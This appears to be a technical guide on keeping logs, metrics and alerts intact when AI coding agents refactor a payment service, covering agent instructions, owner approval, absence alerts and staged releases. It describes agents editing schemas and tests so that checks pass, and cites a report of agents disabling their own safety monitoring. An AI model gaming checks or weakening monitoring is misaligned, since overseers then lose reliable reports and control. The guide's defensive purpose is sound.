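None of the three checks the wording of the failure message. An event identifier keeps the customer-support parser working when the wording changes, and dual emission gives the team time to move the alert to a new counter. Neither helps with the last three rows, because nobody would know that anything needed moving.

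### When an instruction is enough

A team can write its conventions into the instruction file that agents read, or block merges that break them. Instructions are easy to write, but agents failed to follow most of the logging requests in the small sample that Ouatiti and colleagues examined.

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) is a developer's account of building an internal dashboard with agents and automatic checks. After the developer introduced rules about which folders could use code from which others, the agent broke them a handful of times, then corrected itself when it saw the error messages. Those messages explained the purpose of the rule as well as the violation. A telemetry check could do the same:

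```
payment_failures has disappeared. The PaymentsFailing alert reads it.
Restore the name, or ask the monitoring team to approve a replacement.
```

The developer also let the agent raise certain limits slightly when it judged a refactoring unnecessary. The agent often raised the limit on function complexity, the only one whose message didn't say that raising it should be a rare exception. A check that the agent may relax is therefore closer to an instruction. The exceptions it made were still a good place to start the code review. This was one application with hardly any written guidance, so it doesn't show how much better checks work than instructions.

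An instruction is probably enough where a mistake would do little harm and somebody would notice it, such as in the style of new debugging messages or the name of a metric on a chart that staff look at every day. Signals whose loss would go unnoticed, which in the payment service's inventory are the failure-rate alert and the customer-support parser, need a check that blocks the merge. If nobody has written a test for what a counter means, a reviewer has to trace the calls by hand, because neither an instruction nor a comparison of names is enough.

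Instructions have another use, which is to make the agent report what it did. A short version for the payment service could read:

```
TELEMETRY

Protected signals. Keep the name, type, unit, labels, log level
and meaning of each one:
- metric payment_requests: rises by 1 for each payment
- metric payment_failures: rises by 1 for each failed payment
- log event payment.failed: one per failed payment, level ERROR,
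  with the field order_id

If the task seems to need a change to a protected signal, stop and ask.

Do not edit alert rules, parser patterns, the telemetry schema or
their tests in the same pull request as the program.

In the pull request, under the heading "Telemetry changes", list every
log message, metric, label, log level and logger name that you added,
changed, moved or removed. Include counters that other code now reaches.
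If there are none, write "None".
```

The list of protected signals should come from the inventory and be short enough for a person to remember most of it. The reviewer should check the agent's report against an automatic comparison of the two versions, especially if the report reads "None". In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on routine tasks had weakened its internal safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

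### Who may approve a change

All of these checks compare the program with a reference, such as a stored list, a schema or an expected number. An agent that can edit both can make them agree. For example, it could change the description of `payment_requests` in the schema to "Rises by one for each call to the gateway" and the expected number in the counting test to 2. Every check would then pass, but the alert would still be wrong.

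This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent whose task is to make the tests pass may reasonably conclude that the old expectation is out of date. Having the agent write the tests itself doesn't help much either. In the dashboard project, the tests ran one file in full, but the file had no tests of its own, and 13 faults planted in it went undetected.

Alert rules, parser patterns, telemetry schemas and their tests should therefore have an owner other than the author of the change. The person who gave the agent its task counts as an author too. On GitHub, a team can set this up with a file that assigns owners to folders:

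```
/telemetry/schema/      @shop/monitoring
/telemetry/tests/       @shop/monitoring
/alerts/                @shop/on-call
/parsers/support/       @shop/customer-support
/.github/CODEOWNERS     @shop/monitoring
```

The last line protects the file itself. The assignments block a merge only if the repository's settings require an owner's approval, and the agent's account must not be able to change those settings.

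The best owner is whoever would suffer if the monitor failed. The engineers who get paged have a reason to ask why the alert's denominator has doubled, and customer support knows whether it still needs the order numbers. Another AI agent can look for problems first, but its approval shouldn't replace the owner's.

*Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a similar division of work that OpenTelemetry has been testing, in which agents add telemetry to software frameworks for AI applications. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan, write the code to follow the published conventions, and use Weaver to check what the code emits. Engineers review both the plan and the resulting pull request. Reviewing the plan lets them object to a bad name before any monitor depends on it.

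### What conventions cost

Conventions slow changes down. Under Kubernetes' rules, a developer who wants to add a label to a stable metric has to create a second metric and deprecate the first, which then stays for at least nine months. This would be excessive for the payment service, because its alert still works when a counter gains a label. Rules like those Kubernetes has for beta metrics, which allow new labels, would suit most services better, as long as someone checks the few alerts that evaluate each series separately.

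The waiting period can also be shorter. Kubernetes needs months because its developers can't see their users' alerts. A team that owns both the program and all its monitors could finish a rename in days.

Promising to keep names stable makes bad names last longer, but waiting until every name is right can discourage adoption. OpenTelemetry's Governance Committee concluded from interviews and surveys that the project's complexity and lack of stability were keeping people from using it in production, and it now wants its distributions to be stable by default.

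Review takes time too, and developers may switch off a check that fails too often. *KEP-1209* acknowledges that, at worst, the check on stable metrics could hold up merges. Developers could then disable it, but the proposal notes that this would let them merge breaking changes again.

The simplest way to limit all of these drawbacks is to protect few signals. Kubernetes treats a metric as alpha, meaning it has no stability guarantee, unless a developer gives it another level. A team can likewise let new signals start without guarantees, and should protect a signal once someone builds an important alert on it. An automatic check can enforce this by rejecting any new alert rule that reads an unprotected metric.

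## Detecting missing logs and metrics after release

Tests run before a merge cover only the failures, settings and monitors the team has thought of. In production, a program runs under conditions that nobody reproduced in testing, and its telemetry passes through other software on the way to the monitors. Aviator's *A Guide to Unit Testing Prometheus Alerts* warns that an alert can pass its test but fail to fire in production because the data there lacks a label such as `cluster`. Other faults depend on timing or heavy traffic, or take days to build up.

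Microsoft and Cloudflare each lost customers' logs through faults like these in 2024. Both companies had changed the software that carries logs rather than refactoring the programs that write them, so only some of the lessons apply here.

### How Microsoft lost security logs

Microsoft's cloud services use a small program to collect log entries and upload them to a central system. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the company's preliminary review of the failure. Microsoft had changed the program to address a limit in its logging service. After the change, parts of the program could wait for each other forever if it received rapid instructions to switch to a new upload address while it was still sending to the old one.

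Starting on 2 September 2024, affected copies of the program gradually stopped uploading log entries but continued to collect and store them locally. A restart cleared the fault and sent the stored entries. If the local storage filled up before the restart, new entries overwrote the oldest ones, which Microsoft could not recover.

The published details give periods, not amounts. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* lists them by service, including these:

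| Service | Period in 2024 | What was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Entra (sign-ins) | 5 September to 3 October | Sign-in and activity logs |
| Sentinel (security monitoring) | 5 September to 3 October | Security alerts |
| Logic Apps (automated tasks) | 8 to 20 September | Platform logs |
| Trusted Signing (software signatures) | 8 to 27 September | Signing logs, so Microsoft billed too little |

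Customers' services stayed up, so no outage drew attention to the loss. Microsoft had released the change through its safe deployment process, which didn't reveal the problem. The company detected it on 5 September, according to Ferreira's *Multiple Services*. Public accounts don't identify the check that found it, and cloudscout.one's *MC903318* (2024) shows that only certain administrators at customer organisations can open the final review.

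By 19 September, Microsoft was restarting the affected programs or their servers as a temporary measure. It later told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a service change. Business Insider reported no evidence of cyberattacks resulting from the incident, though missing sign-in logs would make an attack harder to find.

### How Cloudflare lost customers' logs

Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, typically sends customers about 4.5 trillion log entries a day. On 14 November 2024, it added a new type of log. A bug then produced a blank configuration for the program that forwards logs, which indicated that no customer wanted logs (Cloudflare, 2024). Engineers noticed and reversed the change in under five minutes.

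By then, a safety measure had made things worse. When the forwarding program had no configuration, it sent the logs of all customers, including those who hadn't asked for them. Engineers had added this measure when Cloudflare had far fewer customers. A later program in the chain keeps a separate buffer (temporary storage) for each customer's logs, and it suddenly had to create about 40 times as many. Nobody had configured its protections against such an overload, and it stopped responding. Engineers had to reset and restart it.

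Over about three and a half hours, Cloudflare lost roughly 55% of the logs it would normally have sent, or about 360 billion entries if traffic was even through the day. The company fixed the bug and set out to add alerts for both misconfigurations. It also planned overload tests, which it had not been running regularly, to check whether the wider system could cope when the safety measure took effect.

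### Which lessons apply to refactoring

Refactoring can also damage code that runs only when something else has failed. When an agent refactors a program's error handling, the new code may not run in production until months later.

Cloudflare's case also shows that undoing a change doesn't necessarily restore the telemetry, so a team has to check that data is arriving again. Microsoft's case shows that a team may have limited time to save data. After a refactoring, there may be nothing to save, because if the new code never writes a log entry, no local copy exists. If the refactoring only reworded a message, the entries are still in the log under the new wording.

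The deadlock and the overload are specific to systems that move large amounts of data. The checks below don't depend on the cause, but each detects only some kinds of loss.

### An alert on a missing metric

An ordinary alert rule stays silent when its metric disappears, so the team needs a separate rule for that case. Prometheus' *Query functions* describes `absent()`, which returns 1 if a query finds nothing and returns nothing if it finds data. For the payment service, the rule could be:

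```
alert: PaymentFailuresMissing
expr:  absent(payment_failures)
for:   10m
```

If an agent renames the counter, this alert fires after about ten minutes. Writing such a rule for every metric is tedious, so the *Absent Metrics Operator*, an add-on for Prometheus on Kubernetes, generates one for each metric that an existing alert uses. Each generated rule's message includes the name of the existing alert that may no longer work.

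The rule can't detect a dropped label, because the metric still exists without it. For that, Grafana suggests looking for groups that had data in the past 24 hours but not in the past ten minutes:

```
group by (country) (present_over_time(payment_failures[24h]))
unless
group by (country) (present_over_time(payment_failures[10m]))
```

This alert also stops by itself after a day, when the old data leaves the 24-hour window. If an agent's change goes live on Friday evening and nobody reads the alert on Saturday, the alert will have cleared by Monday.

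Most false alarms come from services that a team has shut down on purpose and from labelled series that have had no events since a restart. PromLabs' *Dealing with Missing Time Series in Prometheus* (2023) describes the second problem.

The behaviour also varies between products. Elastic's *Range vector functions* states that its version of `absent_over_time`, a related Prometheus function, can't flag a metric that is entirely absent. Grafana's own alerting sends a "resolved" notification if one series of a firing alert disappears, and only an attached note shows that the series went missing. A team should therefore remove a metric on purpose in a test environment to see how its own system responds.

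### An alert that always fires

An absence alert is useless if the alerting system itself has stopped. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* recommends a rule that always fires, with an expression as simple as `vector(1)`. Prometheus sends the alert every few minutes to a service outside the company's network, which notifies the team if the alert stops arriving.

How quickly a failure is detected depends on how long the outside service waits for a message. Alertdog, a small open-source receiver listed on Ecosyste.ms, checks every two minutes by default and pages someone after five minutes without a message. Stapelberg (2015) described a slower version, in which a script checks the recipient's inbox each morning for a daily test alert. This can take a day to reveal a failure, but it confirms that the email arrived.

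A brief network fault or a planned restart can cause a false alarm. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists wrong credentials and firewalls among the real problems that can stop the alert from arriving. The alert must also go to a recipient that will notice when it stops. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* documents a database product that sends this alert to nobody, to avoid noise, so a customer would need another way to notice its disappearance.

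This check doesn't read the program's own telemetry, so the alert would still arrive on time if an agent deleted every counter in the payment service.

### A regular test event

A test event can check the whole route from the program to the recipient. *Practical Techniques for Monitoring Your Security Data Pipeline (2 of 2)* (French, 2024) describes a test set up for security logs from GitHub. Every hour, a script makes a harmless request to GitHub, which should create a log entry. Forty-five minutes later, other scripts check that the entry has reached Google's security monitoring system and set off a test alert. If either the entry or the alert is missing, the team gets a message. Otherwise, the system closes the test alert automatically.

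A few days after French started the checks, they revealed a gap of about four hours in the logs, caused by a fault at another company. The monitoring system had been reading the right storage location, but it found no new files there and treated this as normal. When the missing logs arrived later, the detection rules raised the delayed alerts.

With this schedule, the team learns of a break 45 to 105 minutes after it happens, depending on when the last test event got through. Logs that arrive more than 45 minutes late cause a false alarm, as does a fault in the checking script.

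The event has to come from the real program. Hutelmyer (2022), in *Synthetics*, proposes sending imitation log entries to the log collector at regular intervals, one for each detection rule, and lists awareness of changed logs among the benefits. But if an agent renames a field in the program, the imitation entry will keep the old name and the test will still pass. Imitation entries do test the rule and the route after the collector, and are useful when the real event would be dangerous to cause.

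For the payment service, a script could place an hourly order with a test card that the gateway always refuses, using "test" as the country. It would then check three things:

- The customer-support parser has extracted the test order's number.
- `payment_requests{country="test"}` has risen by one.
- `payment_failures{country="test"}` has risen by one.

The agent's helper function would raise the first counter by two, so this test also detects the double counting. The real failure-rate alert and customer support's list should exclude test orders, but the exclusion must be narrow enough not to hide real orders.

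### The usual volume of each message

A team can also count how often each log template appears and look for changes. This requires no new code in the program, but it isn't obvious how long a message must be missing before its absence indicates a problem.

Suppose a template normally appears *n* times a day, at random and independent times. Under this assumption, called a Poisson model, the chance of seeing none in *t* days is e^(-*nt*). For a message such as "Refund N sent" that appears twice a day, the chance that it is absent by luck falls like this:

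```
after 1 day:     e^(-2 × 1)    = 13.5%
after 2.3 days:  e^(-2 × 2.3)  =  1%
after 3.5 days:  e^(-2 × 3.5)  =  0.1%
```

One silent day is therefore weak evidence, but three or four are strong. In general, the chance reaches 1% after about 4.6/*n* days and 0.1% after about 6.9/*n* days:

| Normal frequency | Silence with a 1% chance | Silence with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a minute | 28 seconds | 41 seconds |
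| Once an hour | 4.6 hours | 6.9 hours |
| Twice a day | 2.3 days | 3.5 days |
| Once a week | 32 days | 48 days |
| Once a year | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

The chance that a silent message has been lost also depends on how likely the change was to lose it in the first place. If one in 20 such changes loses the message (an invented figure), the chance of a loss is 28% after one silent day. After 2.3 days it is 84% rather than 99%, even though a working message would have only a 1% chance of staying silent that long.

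The model can also be used to estimate the number of false alarms. A template that appears *n* times a day has *n* gaps a day, and each gap exceeds the limit *t* with probability e^(-*nt*). If the payment service has 40 templates that each appear twice a day, and the limit is set so that 1% of gaps exceed it by chance, there will be 40 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.8 false alarms a day, and people would soon ignore them. Lowering that chance to 0.1% and monitoring only the 12 templates that have a known reader would reduce this to about one false alarm every six weeks.

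Real messages are less regular than this. A job that writes 14 messages every Sunday night also averages two a day, but is silent for six days a week. Shops are quiet at night, and failures come in bursts. Before relying on the formula, the team should look up the longest gap in the past few months and compare each period with the same hours of earlier weeks.

Some changes make a message less frequent without removing it. If the program catches charge errors too early, "Payment failed for order N" still appears for failed verifications, but perhaps once a minute instead of ten times. Over ten minutes, the team would see about 10 messages instead of the expected 100, give or take roughly 10, and that drop is clear enough for an alert. A reworded message is even quicker to spot, because a new template appears at about the same rate as the old one did.

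### A staged release

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a staged release, also called a canary release, in which a team sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares the two versions before sending it more. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen recommend this method as a safeguard against bad code as AI writes more of the code. Their company, CloudKitchens, uses it for over 80% of its service releases.

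Tools that compare a new version's metrics with the old version's may ignore missing metrics. In Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, a metric with no data doesn't affect its group's score by default, according to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*. A renamed failure counter would drop out of the comparison, and the release could pass on the remaining metrics. The `mustHaveData` setting makes missing data count as a failure, but it is off by default, according to Spinnaker's *Configure a canary*. For error metrics, the documentation suggests replacing missing data with zeros. A comparison that checks only for an increase in errors would then accept a version that had stopped counting them.

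Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* says the two versions also need identical metrics and labels. The team should therefore compare the lists of metric names and log templates before comparing the values. It should divide each value by the number of payments, taken from a source outside the program, such as the payments database. If the team used `payment_requests` instead, a double count would distort the comparison.

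If the new version gets 5% of 1,000 payments a minute, the double counting is visible almost immediately, as 100 requests for 50 payments. A lost failure message takes longer to detect. At a normal failure rate of 1%, the new version should write one every two minutes on average, so the chance that a working version would write none falls to 1% after about nine minutes. If the whole service writes a message only twice a day, the new version should write it once every ten days on average, and reaching the same 1% level would take 46 days.

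A longer trial finds more faults but delays the release, and a larger one exposes more customers to any fault. New Relic adds that comparing more metrics produces more false signals. The gradual fault at Microsoft is a reason to keep monitoring after the trial ends.

The table shows which faulty changes to the payment service each check would catch, assuming the staged release treats missing data as a failure and also compares log templates.

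| Change | Absence alert | Always-firing alert | Hourly test order | Volume per template | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure counter renamed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each payment counted as two requests | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health checks counted as payments | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Charge errors caught before counting | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure message reworded | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

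### Alerts for rare events

An alert for something that happens once a year is the hardest to protect. By the formula above, its message would have to be missing for more than four and a half years before the absence was meaningful evidence of a problem, and a staged release would almost certainly end before the event occurred. An absence alert doesn't help much either. Datadog's *Migrating to On Missing Data Configuration* advises that a monitor that counts errors should show "OK" when there is no data. This is sensible for most monitors, but it also hides a lost signal. Starting a counter at zero confirms that the counter exists, but not that the program will ever increase it.

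Someone therefore has to cause the event on purpose. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes such a test of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative actions that the tool logs. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, carried out some of these actions and waited 24 hours. Four kinds of action left no record, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the logging of its conversations, both of which an attacker might want to do.

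Microsoft corrected the logging by 5 October, and the researchers confirmed that all four events now appeared. When they repeated the test in November, the logs again omitted the same two kinds of action. In later tests, the logs included them only some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. The cause isn't public and may have nothing to do with refactoring, but logging that passes a test one month can fail it the next.

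If a team tests every three months, a loss could go unnoticed for three months, so it makes sense to run an extra test after any change to the code that detects or reports the event. Tools can reduce the work. Datadog Security Labs built Threatest to automate tests that imitate an attack and check for the expected alert, and Google Cloud's *Verify data ingestion with test rules* describes ready-made rules that an administrator can trigger with a harmless change to a server's settings. When the real event would do damage, such as the loss of a whole data centre, the team has to cause it in a test environment, which leaves the production route partly untested.

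### What to do after finding a loss

1. **Restore the old signal.** The team should take the exact message, metric name and place of counting from the project's version history. If somebody already relies on the new signal, the program can send both for a while. Rolling back the whole release may be quicker, but the repair isn't complete until a test event has reached the recipient.

2. **Establish the unobserved period.** It starts when the first copy of the new version went live, not when someone noticed. It can differ between monitors, as it did between Microsoft's services. Customers who depend on another company's logs should look for gaps themselves. Mitiga warned Microsoft's customers not to assume they were unaffected because they had received no notice, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two companies that had lost data without being told.

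3. **Recover what other records allow.** A search for the new wording finds reworded messages, and a query for the new name finds a renamed counter's data. The team can then run the parser or alert rule on this data to see what it would have reported. If the program never wrote the entry, another system may have a record of the same event. The gateway, for instance, has its own list of refused charges. Such substitutes can be incomplete. For the gap in Copilot Studio, Datadog Security Labs suggested searching sign-in records, which show who used the tool but not which settings they changed.

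4. **Re-examine decisions made during that period.** Customer support may have contacted nobody because its list was empty, and engineers may have closed a bug because its errors seemed to have stopped. The team may also have merged more of the agent's changes because no alert fired after the first one. Any anomaly detector that learned from the incomplete logs needs retraining, and invoices based on them need checking.
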